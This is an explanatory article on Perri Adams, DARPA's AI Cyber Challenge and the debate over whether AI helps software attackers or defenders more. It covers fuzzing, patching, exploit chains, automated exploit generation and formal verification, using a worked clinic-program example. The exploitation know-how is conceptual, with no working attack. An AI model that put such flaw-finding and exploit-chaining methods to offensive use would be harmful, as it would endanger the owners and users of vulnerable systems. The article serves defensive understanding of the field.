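# Perri Adams on whether AI favors attackers or defenders in cybersecurity

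## Who is Perri Adams, and what does it mean for AI to favor attackers or defenders?

Perri Adams is a computer security researcher who created the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest for systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. DARPA, the US defense research agency, ran the contest from 2023 to 2025. Adams has since spoken widely about AI and software flaws, and much of what she has said relates to the dispute over whether AI does more to help people who attack computer systems or people who protect them. The dispute is hard to settle partly because both groups start by looking for flaws in a program.

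### Career

Adams studied computer science at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, where she belonged to the computer security club, and then worked on US government projects at Boeing and at the contractor Two Six Technologies. She also played capture the flag, a hacking contest built around deliberately flawed programs. According to the author's note to *Responsible Cyber Offense* (2021), by Adams, Aitel and colleagues, she competed in the 2018 and 2020 finals of the best-known of these contests, at the DEF CON hacker convention. Teams in those finals both defend and attack, since each has to repair its own copy of the same programs while breaking into everyone else's. By 2022 she was one of the contest's organizers, according to DARPA's speaker page, *Ms. Perri Adams*.

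Adams began at DARPA as a technical advisor and in June 2022 became a program manager, someone who conceives and oversees research carried out by outside teams. Her work in that job led to AIxCC, which she discussed as its program manager in October 2023 in *The AI Cyber Challenge* (2023), an episode of DARPA's podcast. She then became special assistant to the director and, according to her DARPA staff page, *Perri Adams*, advised people at the agency and elsewhere in government on AI and security. She had left that post by the time she gave *Automating Your Job?*, her keynote at the 2025 OffensiveCon conference.

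Her latest dated biography accompanies her keynote on 27 February 2026 at the NDSS Symposium, an academic security conference. It lists her as a fellow at Dartmouth's Institute for Security Technology Studies and an adjunct professor at SAIS, Johns Hopkins University's international affairs school. Three months later, the notes to her Security Conversations podcast interview, *Perri Adams on Proof Engines, LLMs, and the New Era* (2026), introduce her in connection with AIxCC and mention no newer post.

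### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose a clinic runs a program that keeps ten appointments in a list. A user sends a number and the program returns the appointment at that position, but the programmer forgot to make it check that the number is between one and ten. When somebody asks for item eleven, the program reads the memory just past the end of the list and returns whatever is there, which may be gibberish or part of another patient's record.

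The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that someone can use to make software do what its owner did not intend. An *exploit* is an input or program that uses the vulnerability. An attacker can easily ask for item eleven but usually can't get something valuable back every time, because the attacker has to know what lies beyond the list and the layout of memory can change between runs. Adams and her co-authors wrote in 2021 that computers randomize some values and behave unpredictably in other ways, and that an exploit that works on one version of a program may fail on another or crash the machine.

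If the software's maker has not yet had time to issue a fix, the flaw is a *zero-day*. The fix is called a *patch*, and here it might be one line of code that rejects any number outside the range. The patch protects the clinic only after the clinic installs it. This step is called *deployment*, and it can come months after the patch, or never.

People find such flaws by reading code, and also by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on many altered inputs and watching for failures. A fuzzer might send the clinic's program zero, minus one, eleven, a billion and a string of letters. Reading a little past the end of a list often causes no visible crash, so testers usually add checks that halt the program as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't. Fuzzing requires the tester to run the program and observe it, which is difficult on the small computers inside industrial equipment. Abraham Clements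 and colleagues, whose work was on the NDSS Symposium program the same day as Adams's keynote, write that the complexity of these systems has limited researchers' ability even to watch them execute. They start only the task they want to test inside an emulator, a program that imitates the original hardware.

No amount of fuzzing covers everything. A program that makes forty independent yes-or-no decisions has 2^40 possible paths, a little over a trillion. At a million runs a second, a tester would need about thirteen days to try each path once. With sixty decisions, it would take more than 36,000 years. Computer scientists call this state explosion. In the abstract of the OffensiveCon keynote, Adams listed it and the halting problem among the "fundamental realities of computer science" that bear on what AI can do here. The halting problem is to decide whether a program will eventually stop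 on a given input, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this for every program and every input. It follows that no tool can decide for every program whether it will ever read past the end of a list. People can still prove particular programs safe, but no general method can find every flaw in every program. This limit hurts defenders more than attackers, because a defender wants to find all the flaws and an attacker can make do with one.

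### The offense-defense balance

The *offense-defense balance* is how hard it is to attack systems successfully compared with how hard it is to protect them. AI favors attackers if it helps them more than it helps defenders, so both sides can improve greatly without changing the balance. A claim about the balance can describe its present state or how AI is changing it. Someone can consistently believe that attackers have the advantage now and that AI is reducing it.

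Attackers and defenders can use the same tool for finding flaws. In the clinic example, its output would be something like "the program fails on the number eleven, at this line". A defender could use that report to add the check, and an attacker could use it to start on an exploit. Anthropic faced this problem on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model for this kind of work. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), both the company's own tests and outside evaluations pointed to significant advances in finding vulnerabilities and producing exploits for them. Because the same skill would also help attackers, Anthropic limited the model to a few major technology companies to try to get it to defenders first.

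Attackers and defenders face different work after a flaw is discovered. An attacker needs one usable flaw and one machine that still has it, while a defender has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real, write a patch that removes it without breaking anything else, and install that patch on every machine that runs the software. Each of those steps can stall. For some software, the source code, the human-readable text that programmers edit, is no longer available. Henny Sipma and colleagues at Aarno Labs, also on the NDSS Symposium program, observe that patching such software takes scarce expertise and special tools. Once a patch exists, an owner may not know that a device needs it. Daniel Huici and colleagues, on the same program, call tracking known vulnerabilities through the software built into devices an open challenge, because the published description of a flaw is hard to match to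 the code that manufacturers shipped.

A patch can also help attackers, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program and see what changed, which points to the flaw. Machines that have not yet received the patch are then in more danger than before its release. So faster discovery helps defenders only as far as the later steps keep pace. In March 2026, three prominent security figures, Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos, told Otto (2026), in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them. That September, Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, said AI had exposed long-standing problems rather than creating new ones, as Starks (2026) reported in *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*. Both statements can be true. If the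 flaws already existed, AI has sped up their discovery and left a backlog for the people who have to fix them.

Attackers face difficulties too. In October 2025, Adams's institute at Dartmouth gathered thirty specialists to discuss offensive operations. *From Chaos to Capability*, by DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus, reports the results. One participant, with more than 25 years of experience building exploits, said that faster updates had shortened the time available to develop them. A single Apple update often forces a whole community of exploit developers to rework their tools. An attacker may need only one flaw, but a patch can remove it overnight. Participants also thought that AI might make exploits cheaper to produce, though they had seen no public leap yet. They met about six months before Anthropic announced Mythos.

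Participants in the same discussion agreed that many real operations don't need a new zero-day. Attackers try stolen passwords on other accounts or exploit misconfigured servers. Those routes would stay open even if software had no flaws, so knowing who gains more from AI in the search for vulnerabilities answers only part of the question of whether AI favors attackers or defenders.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank with which Adams has worked, examined the arguments on both sides and concluded that attackers and defenders have too many different goals for AI to make either side dominant overall. AI adds to the defenders' work by making the digital world larger and more complicated, and AI components are often vulnerable themselves. But AI could also take over tasks that currently overwhelm defenders. Defenders, unlike attackers, control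 the systems under attack and can put delays and obstacles in an intruder's way. CSET concluded that defenders could gain more from AI than attackers do if the AI performs those tasks reliably and if defenders keep up with the faster discovery of vulnerabilities and new methods of attack. Mandia, Adamski and Stamos thought defenders were failing to keep up.

### "Responsible Cyber Offense"

Adams had taken a position on the balance between attackers and defenders well before AIxCC. On 2 August 2021, the national security site Lawfare published an article she wrote with Dave Aitel, George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and JD Work of the Marine Corps University. She was then working with US government bodies as a technical expert, and the article carries a notice that it does not represent official policy. Because the article is joint work, it is unclear which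 of its claims began with Adams, though she put her name to all of them.

Adams and three colleagues start from two break-ins. Russian state hackers broke into SolarWinds, a Texas software company, and planted a backdoor, or hidden means of access, in a product used by thousands of organizations, including the State and Treasury Departments. Soon afterwards, hackers whom the White House identified as Chinese government operatives used an accidental flaw in Microsoft's Exchange software to install backdoors on hundreds of thousands of servers. Congress and the press cared far more about SolarWinds, but Adams and colleagues thought the Exchange hack deserved more concern. The Russian team shut down almost all of its backdoors without using them and went after a small number of chosen targets. The Exchange team broke into any server it could find and protected its backdoors with easily guessed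 passwords, which left tens of thousands of networks open to ransomware gangs. Adams and colleagues call the SolarWinds operation "somewhat responsible hacking", much like the United States' own spying.

They argue for restraint because a victim who finds an intruder partway through an operation cannot be sure whether it is a spy or a saboteur. Both break into networks in much the same way, often with the same tools, and the difference may show only at the end, when the spy copies files or the saboteur destroys them. If a careless spy accidentally crashes a hospital's computers, the victim may take it for an attack and retaliate. The authors conclude that major powers "must make offensive operations more predictable" and propose rules for doing so. Hackers should test their tools before use, choose targets deliberately, and secure their backdoors against criminals. They should not route an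 operation through medical devices, even as a stepping stone. Self-spreading worms should have limits on where they can go and a switch that stops them. Governments should keep records of what their operators do so that someone can review it.

The article comes closest to the later debate about AI in its section on worms. The authors want automation under control, but part of their remedy is a more capable program that can recognize where it is and avoid forbidden targets. They write that in almost all cases "a smarter worm is a safer and more responsible worm". The claim is sensible for a worm whose builder wants restraint, but it offers little reassurance about other builders.

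The authors argue that a ban on, say, all attacks through software suppliers would be vague and impossible to enforce, and that rivals such as Russia and China have no reason to give up a method they expect the United States to keep using. A mutual promise to avoid reckless techniques would require less and, they argue, be easier to check, since recklessness tends to leave traces that analysts can document. They concede that their rules would do nothing in the near term about blatantly dangerous governments, and that one misfire proves little about a state's habits. These are large concessions, because the rules would have to reach people like the Exchange hackers. DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, fairly summarizes the article as holding that cyber operations can be legitimate if they respect technical safeguards. Governments have not settled the matter since. Four years later,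 Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025) still found that existing frameworks, including the United Nations norms, often failed to give clear guidance on what counts as irresponsible.

The proposal rests on a bleak view of defense. "The offense has an asymmetric advantage," the authors wrote, because finding one way into a system will always be easier than closing every way in. They expected many of the technical problems behind that advantage to last for decades. They still supported spending on defense, but warned that better technology would not be enough without the right incentives and wide deployment. Two years later, Adams was running a contest to automate two parts of the defender's job, finding flaws and writing patches.

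## How was AIxCC meant to help defenders, and what did it show?

Adams announced AIxCC on 9 August 2023 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. According to SC Media's *DARPA sponsors competition for AI innovation and cybersecurity* (2023), she called cybersecurity "always a race between offense and defense" with "no silver bullet", but saw "a promising path to keep defenses one step ahead". The word "keep" seems to imply that defenders were already ahead, whereas her article two years earlier gave the advantage to attackers. But a launch speech is a poor guide to anyone's considered view, and she claimed only that AI had the potential to help.

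She also said that "AI is not enough", which was an argument for a contest rather than a remark about the limits of the technology. In her next sentence she asked for a "force multiplier" to bring top thinkers into one room. Dark Reading's *DARPA Launches 2-Year Contest to Build AI Tools to Fix Vulnerabilities* (2023) reports the same point as a call for a "forcing function". She wanted tools that could read in a piece of software and return, "Hey, I found all of these bugs and here are fixes".

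Five weeks later, in a webinar on 14 September reported by MeriTalk, Adams said that large language models had found some vulnerabilities in code but had limitations and needed "significant progress". She said they had to be combined with older computer science. She still held this view after the semifinal in August 2024, when she told reporters that AI could be a "revolutionary add-on to existing program analysis methods", according to CyberScoop's *DARPA competition shows promise of using AI to find and patch bugs*. Program analysis covers techniques, such as fuzzing, for working out what code does.

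### Rules that favored defense

Entrants had to build a *cyber reasoning system*, a program that finds and patches vulnerabilities on its own. DARPA had run an earlier contest for such systems, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the technical report on AIxCC's winning system, the systems in that contest found, exploited and patched flaws in simplified programs on an artificial computer. AIxCC used real open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Its entrants' systems no longer attacked programs, except to produce inputs that caused crashes as evidence of a flaw.

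The scoring rewarded patching a flaw more than proving it existed. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest by finalists and organizers, lists the points used in the final. A working patch earned three to six points, an input that proved a flaw existed earned one or two, and a correct verdict on someone else's bug report earned at most one. Teams could gain up to seven more points by grouping the proof, patch and report for the same flaw, and could lose as many by grouping them wrongly, because a muddled report wastes a developer's time.

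Teams also lost points for incorrect submissions. The organizers multiplied a team's points on each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r is the share of its submissions that were correct. The penalty was mild, since a team that was right half the time kept about 94% of its points. But Theori, a security company that took the risk of submitting unproven patches, lost about 16 points and would otherwise have finished second.

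Andrew Carney, who had taken over from Adams as program manager by August 2024, explained in OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that the organizers did not want to make life harder for the maintainers of open-source projects, who are often volunteers. A bug report without a fix gives a maintainer more work. DARPA (2025) released the final's scoring guide in March 2025, so the exact weights are better credited to Carney's team than to Adams, but she had proposed pairing bugs with fixes from the start.

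The choice of open-source infrastructure code also favored defenders. When it launched the competition, DARPA (2023) cited a Linux Foundation estimate that open-source software is part of roughly 80% of modern software stacks, including those in cars, power grids and factories. One repair can therefore protect many users. Attackers can already read this code, and its maintainers rarely have the money or staff to search it as thoroughly as attackers can.

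Adams had also promised in September 2023 to design the systems "to fit within the software development process". In the final, a system received a task when developers would normally want help: when they released a new version, merged a change into the code or got a warning from another security tool. If a tool catches a flaw when a programmer submits the code, the flaw may never reach a user, and then nobody has to deploy a patch.

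### What the public release gives attackers

To collect prizes, finalists had to release their systems under an open-source license. DARPA (2024) said the rule was meant to get the technology to developers and defenders faster. Attackers can also download the systems. They have little use for the part that writes patches, but they could use the part that searches code for flaws and produces inputs that trigger them. Such an input is a first step toward a break-in, though well short of one.

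DARPA's leaders spoke about this risk only in general terms. According to GovExec's *DARPA edges closer to using AI to expose cyber vulnerabilities* (2024), Stefanie Tompkins, then the agency's director, told reporters that DARPA shared the general concern about generative AI and was asking whether it could use the technology "for the power of good". In DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), her successor, Stephen Winchell, said the release would give defenders "a much-needed edge" when adversaries were using AI themselves. Adams's launch statements say AI has this potential "when used responsibly", a qualifier that does not address deliberate misuse.

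Zhang and colleagues faced the problem more directly. They list the conversion of these systems into automatic exploit generators among the possible harms of their own work. They argue that because the systems repair flaws as well as find them, defenders can patch flaws before malicious actors exploit them. They compare this to OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that defenders run the tools first and that users install the patches. The organizers privately told maintainers about the real flaws found in the final and withheld the details until a fix came out or 90 days had passed.

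### INGOTS and the measurement of danger

In June 2023, two months before AIxCC, DARPA (2023) announced another program under Adams, Intelligent Generation of Tools for Security (INGOTS), which focused on how to decide which flaws to fix first. In GovCIO Media & Research's *DARPA Program Aims to Expose and Correct Unidentified Security Flaws*, Adams said that developers faced a fast-growing number of potential vulnerabilities and often failed to patch the dangerous ones because they did not understand their cause or severity.

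Severity is hard to judge because attackers combine flaws in sequences called *exploit chains*. To take over a phone, an attacker might use one flaw in the web browser to run code inside the sealed compartment where the browser runs, a second to get out of the compartment, and a third to control the operating system. A developer who looked at the second flaw alone might rank it low because nobody can reach it from outside. Adams said that risk therefore depends on "the complex relationships between neighboring vulnerabilities".

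INGOTS was meant to rank flaws by whether an attacker could chain them together and use them. People would be able to step in, unlike in AIxCC, where the systems were fully automatic. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers seek to use artificial intelligence (AI) to uncover cyber security* lists the intended targets as mobile operating systems, the software that runs a phone's cellular radio, and Wi-Fi and Bluetooth.

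This kind of research helps both attackers and defenders, because the most convincing way to show that a flaw is dangerous is to exploit it. The 2023 plan already included automatic ways to generate proofs of vulnerability. DARPA later decided that the program needed a different structure and issued a new call for proposals. The current description, DARPA's *INGOTS*, is more explicit about the method: the program is to "accelerate and automate the creation and maintenance of exploit chains" so that researchers can use them to test complex systems. A working chain shows defenders which links to break, and breaking any one may be enough, but it also gives attackers most of an attack. AIxCC favored defense because it delivered a patch along with the flaw, which INGOTS does not do.

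### How the winning system works

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won AIxCC with its system, Atlantis. The clinic's appointment program, with its missing check, can show what such a system does.

The first step is to find an input that makes the program misbehave. Team Atlanta ran three separate bug-finding systems, one for programs written in C, one for Java and one for both, so that a failure in one would not stop the others. Much of the work was fuzzing. Language models helped by reading the code and generating promising first inputs, so that the fuzzer could start from something like a real appointment request instead of random characters. Other agents, driven by language models, read the code and tried to write an input that would trigger a bug directly.

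Next the system has to prove that the flaw exists. It runs the program on its candidate input, say the number eleven, with the kind of memory checks that testers add in fuzzing. If the program stops, the flaw is real. The checks act as a *verifier*, a program that mechanically decides whether a proposed answer is correct, and they filter out a language model's false reports.

Several agents, each built differently, then try to write a patch, such as the clinic's one-line fix. Atlantis tests each patch by rebuilding the program, entering eleven again and running the project's own tests, which would show whether a request for appointment three still returns appointment three. It stops when one patch passes. Testing is slow on large programs. The team reports that it takes more than ten minutes for nginx, a widely used web server.

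The last stage is the weak point. A patch can pass every test and still be wrong. For instance, it can catch and hide all of a program's errors, which stops the crash but leaves the flaw. To see how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler patching tools the contest's planted flaws and had experts read the patches that passed the automatic checks. The experts rejected 20 of 53 from one tool and 26 of 57 from the other. Some patches put an arbitrary limit on an endless loop without fixing it, and one stopped an image decoder from crashing but got the colors wrong at the edges. Roughly 16% to 21% of the more accurate finalists' patches were incorrect, which is still too many for anyone to install them without reviewing them.

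Team Atlanta concluded that "AI alone isn't enough" and that traditional program analysis remains essential. Adams had said something similar in September 2023, and a later experiment supports both. When Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the 63 planted flaws, it found 34. The contest systems found 22 that the fuzzer had missed, and the researchers credit most of that gain to language models. The models did best when the system knew which lines had just changed, or when an input had to follow a complicated format that random changes would almost never produce.

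### The results

The seven finalists' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, each with $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language model credits. Carney reported in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides from the August 2025 ceremony, that the systems had together found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA later corrected the number of planted flaws to 63, which raised the percentages found and patched. It explained only that the competition's administrator had reviewed the number.

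| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, as announced | Final, as corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

The corrected page also contains an error. It describes the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities that teams identified, but the 43 they patched are 68% of all 63 vulnerabilities. Teams patched 80% of the 54 they found, up from 68% at the semifinal. The systems therefore improved at both finding and patching vulnerabilities, with the larger gain in finding. The comparison is rough because the semifinal used different programs and gave each team only a few hundred dollars of computing, and language models improved between the two rounds.

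The slides define the much-quoted $152 as the cost per successful task, where a task could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on a report or a correct grouping. They put total spending at about $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes. The contest had so few flaws that most of those successes must have been repeats. Dividing total spending by the 43 planted flaws that at least one team patched gives about $8,350 per flaw, but that includes the overlapping work of seven teams. A single team's cost per patched flaw would probably fall between $152 and $8,350. Even the higher figure is far below the top bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which DARPA says can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars.

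Counts of the real flaws differ as well. DARPA announced 18, with 11 patches, all for Java programs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 distinct flaws, 12 of them patched. In *Hack to the Future*, Woeste writes that engineers working for her organization, the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, reproduced 27 issues, but that some were not security problems. The maintainers of one project, for example, warn users to expect any kind of error when it processes a document, so an input that causes an error there does not violate the project's stated behavior. The systems could detect a crash but could not judge whether a project's maintainers would consider it a problem.

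### Limits of the test

The planted flaws are the main reason for caution. Organizers need them because nobody knows what share of a program's real flaws a system has found. But Trail of Bits, which later took second place, warned in *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024) that any old flaws reused in the contest would be covered in language models' training data, so the models might do well there and badly elsewhere. The organizers addressed much of this objection by writing most of the flaws by hand, using old ones as inspiration. The real flaws the systems found are better evidence, but there were few of them.

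The contest also did some of the systems' preparatory work by supplying every scored program with harnesses, small pieces of code that feed inputs to the part under test. Many real projects have none. Reliability may have mattered as much as skill. The network analyzer Wireshark took up about a terabyte once prepared for testing and may have crashed two of the leading systems. Zhang and colleagues think an entrant whose system applied standard techniques without breaking down could have finished in the top three.

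AIxCC measured how well machines can find and patch flaws under time pressure, and it showed a large improvement in a year. No attacker took part, so it did not measure how quickly someone with the same tools and bad intentions could have used the same flaws to break into systems. The results therefore can't show which way the offense-defense balance moved. The 45 minutes also cover only the time until a system submitted a patch to the organizers, leaving out a maintainer's review and deployment.

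### Adoption since the contest

After the final, DARPA offered the seven teams up to $1.4 million more to use their systems on real software. By the time the offer ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Carney said some maintainers had committed fixes nearly identical to those the systems suggested.

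*OSS-CRS*, a March 2026 paper by Chin, Kim and colleagues, reported that all seven systems remained "largely unusable outside their original teams". The teams had built them for cloud servers that the organizers shut down after the final, and Atlantis alone needed more than twenty virtual machines. For half a year, the public release helped volunteer maintainers less than DARPA had hoped. It presumably did little for casual attackers either, but a well-funded intelligence service could have paid engineers to get one working.

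Chin and colleagues, largely from Team Atlanta, built a framework that lets such systems run on an ordinary local machine. They moved Atlantis to it and found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them severe, in eight projects. By late May 2026 the Open Source Security Foundation was hosting the framework, along with FuzzingBrain, another finalist's system. FuzzingBrain had by then found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, and Woeste reports that maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36. Those 36 patches are stronger evidence than the contest's 43, because the flaws were real and the maintainers fixed them. Demand for such help was growing. By June an industry coalition called Athena had processed over 20,000 findings and developed some 2,000 patches, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026).

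The power companies, water utilities and hospitals that DARPA had in mind were slower to adopt the tools. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive in spring 2026 that his company had agreements with "fewer than five" critical infrastructure organizations. Some organizations did not see how the tools would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were enough, and others were interested but could not get permission. Trail of Bits had more success with medical devices, in a project with the US health department that fixed many flaws. But it had to build an entirely new system, because the software in such devices usually comes as machine code without the source, and the AIxCC systems were built to work on source code.

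## Why does Adams think defenders can gain more from AI?

The wrong patches in AIxCC got through because they passed every test the systems ran. A mathematical proof is a stricter check than a test. Adams discussed using language models with *proof engines*, programs that check mathematical arguments mechanically, in a Security Conversations interview published on 26 May 2026 in a series from the Ekoparty conference in Miami. One chapter of the interview, almost eight minutes long, is titled "Why this is bigger for defense than for offense".

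Only the show's notes were available for the interview. They summarize the conversation and list its chapters but don't quote Adams, so the chapter titles may be the hosts' wording, and the reasoning behind them is reconstructed here. The main topics in the notes include "why verifiers and proof engines are the key to effective AI". This fits what she had been saying since 2023, that language models work best when combined with older computer science.

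### Two keynotes in 2025

A year earlier, in May 2025, Adams gave a keynote at OffensiveCon to people who write exploits for a living. In the abstract, she noted that AI-safety discussions had concentrated on a few highly skilled fields, including offensive hacking. She argued that the AI community needed offensive practitioners to understand what the technology "can, and cannot, do".

Part of the reason is that a model's findings are hard to measure, an issue the abstract also raises. A model that crashes a program a hundred times may have found a hundred flaws, one flaw a hundred times, or nothing an attacker could use. The number of crashes doesn't show which, but someone who builds exploits can tell.

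The halting problem and state explosion limit a language model as much as they limit a fuzzer. But a model can guess which few paths are worth checking, as an experienced hacker does, and an attacker can benefit from a good guess without any guarantee. So the theory sets no useful limit on how good AI can become at finding one more flaw.

The abstract doesn't list which tasks models could or couldn't do in 2025. Adams expected it to take "years to fully understand" how AI would affect exploit development, and models have improved a lot since then. Glosner's *A Dummy's Guide to Agentic Exploit Generation* describes AI agents that help turn Linux crashes found by fuzzers into working demonstrations of an attack, with a person making the important decisions. In November 2026, the hosts of the podcast Three Buddy Problem discussed 948 Linux exploits that give an attacker full control of a machine,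 at a total cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each (*Episode Archive*, 2026).

A month later, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat the hardest hacking test the UK's AI Security Institute had built, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*. The test simulates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Any limit on exploit development that Adams described in her May 2025 talk needs checking against these results. Her point about measurement has held up better, since even specialists are struggling to build tests that stay difficult.

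On 26 September 2025, a month after the AIxCC results, Adams gave another keynote at BSides Canberra, titled *AI Cats and Mice* (Adams, 2025). She asked how AI was changing the way vulnerabilities get into software and the way people find them. The abstract describes an "accelerating game of cat and mouse" and doesn't predict a winner.

If a team uses AI to write ten times as much code with half as many flaws per line, it introduces five times as many flaws and has to find and fix them five times as fast to keep up. Keeping flaws out of the code in the first place would be better, and this looks like the most promising use of proof engines.

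### Unreliable models and reliable checks

A language model that often gives fluent but wrong answers can still be useful if a verifier tests every answer and rejects the wrong ones, because the model then only has to be right occasionally. If a model writes a correct proof once in twenty attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof in a hundred independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. The true figure would be lower because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so real attempts aren't independent. The failed attempts use computing time, but they never reach the user.

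This only works if the verifier is very good. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also accepts one in every hundred wrong answers. Out of a hundred attempts, about five are right and about one of the 95 wrong ones is accepted, so roughly one accepted answer in six is wrong. AIxCC's systems ran into this problem with patches.

*The Model Proposes, the Engines Dispose* (2026) describes Veriframe, a program that applies the idea strictly. Veriframe returns an answer only after a formal engine has confirmed every claim in it. It also compares what the engine confirmed with what the answer asserts, because a model can prove something true but irrelevant to the question.

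Attackers can use all of this too. On the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini described finding bugs with a script of about ten lines, which an attacker could also run. The script gives a model a program fitted with a memory checker and prompts it to find an input that triggers the checker. For some programs, this works more often than not.

Sergej Epp starts from the same premise about verifiers but reaches a gloomier conclusion. tl;dr sec's *Winning the AI Cyber Race, SAST at LinkedIn, Detection Engineering* summarized it as "AI offense is beating defense". Attackers can often check their results more easily. They learn at once whether an exploit worked, while a defender looking at an alert may never find out whether it was a real intrusion. This difference in checking may also explain why vulnerability research is "so far ahead" of threat intelligence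 (the study of who is attacking and how), another topic in Adams's interview. A program can confirm a flaw by detecting a crash, but it can't confirm a theory about which government was behind a break-in.

So the verifier argument favors whichever side has the better verifier. To show that defenders have the advantage, Adams needs a kind of check that they can use more fully than attackers can, and formal verification is the obvious candidate.

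### Proving that a number stays in range

*Formal verification* is mathematical proof, checked by machine, that code meets a stated specification. For the clinic's program, with its list of ten appointments, the specification might be that the program never reads memory outside the list. A verification tool works out what must be true at each line of code for the specification to hold. At the line that reads appointment n, the tool needs a proof that 1 ≤ n ≤ 10. Nothing in the original program restricts n, so no proof exists, and the tool can give n = 11 as a counterexample.

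The patched program looks like this:

```
if n < 1 or n > 10: return error
return appointments[n]
```

The computer reaches the second line only if the condition on the first, that n is below 1 or above 10, is false. So at the second line n is at least 1 and at most 10, which is what the tool had to establish. This argument covers every number a user could send, more than four billion if the program stores n in 32 bits, without anyone running the program.

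Loops take more thought. This one prints the whole list:

```
i = 1
while i <= 10:
    print appointments[i]
    i = i + 1
```

Now the tool must prove that 1 ≤ i ≤ 10 at the line that prints. The loop's condition guarantees the upper limit. The lower limit requires an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start of every pass through the loop. Here, "i is at least 1" works. It is true at the start, when i is 1, and it stays true because each pass only adds one to i. A verifier can check this easily, but someone has to think of the invariant first, which can be very hard in a large program.

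A language model can guess invariants. If it guesses "i is never more than 10", the verifier rejects the guess because the tenth pass leaves i at 11. The model then tries again. An invariant also avoids state explosion, since the same proof works for a list of ten and a list of ten million. Checking a finished proof is mechanical and always ends, although the halting problem still means that no procedure can find a proof for every safe program.

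Formal verification has remained rare because it takes far more human labor than programming does, but AI has begun to reduce that labor. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a Microsoft team used language models to verify about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures, producing more than 100,000 lines of checked proof in weeks. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Anthropic's coding tool completed many complex steps alone but still needed an expert "project manager" to guide it overall. Adams's interview has a chapter on whether a layman could use these methods.

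### Why proofs suit defenders

An attacker learns little from a proof that a program is safe, except where not to look. Attackers want an input that triggers a flaw, and fuzzers and memory checkers already helped them find one. Making proofs easier to produce therefore mostly helps people who want to show that a flaw is absent.

They also weaken the most pessimistic argument in Adams's 2021 article, that finding one way into a system will always be easier than closing every way in. The clinic's proof rules out every attack that relies on reading past the end of the list, including attacks nobody has thought of. The attacker then has to find a different kind of flaw or steal a password.

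Defenders also know more about the software and can change it. The maker of a commercial program has its source code, while an attacker often has only the machine code. Both sides can read the source code of open-source software, but the maintainers know best what the program is supposed to do. If a loop is too tangled to prove safe, they can rewrite it until the proof works, while an attacker has to take the program as it is.

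Amazon had the money and patience to do this. According to the company's own account in *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust* (All Things Distributed, 2026), over a decade an Amazon team proved the correctness of its authorization engine, its cryptographic code and its virtualization layer, which lets many customers' systems share the same hardware. A great deal of other software depends on these parts, so proving them correct is unusually worthwhile.

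The most practical idea in the interview notes is to build security checks into AI coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The model would write a function, the verifier would flag any line it couldn't prove safe, and the model would rewrite the function before a programmer saw it. If the checks were on by default in a popular tool, they would protect even code by programmers who have never heard of formal verification. In *The Great Security Update*, a December 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kathleen Fisher of RAND and Byron Cook of Amazon discussed training the coding models themselves to write secure code.

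All this would help new code first. Attackers can search old code today, so defenders may have to wait longer for their gain, even if Adams is right that it is larger.

It is fair to say that Adams wants defenders to adopt AI deliberately if "deliberately" means pairing a model with something that checks its work. DARPA's *CTF, Code, and Critical Infrastructure* (2023) says AIxCC aimed to find flaws automatically and "correctly fix" them, and the 2026 interview takes this concern with correctness further. But the interview notes and keynote abstracts don't use the word "deliberately" or specify which organizations should adopt AI, how quickly, or who should pay.

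### Limits of proof

A program can meet its specification and still be bad. If the clinic's program answered every request with an error message, the proof would be valid because the program would never read outside the list. The proof would also hold if any patient could look up another patient's appointment, since all ten appointments are in range. A tool can't check the privacy rule until somebody writes it down, and nobody has written a full specification for most existing software.

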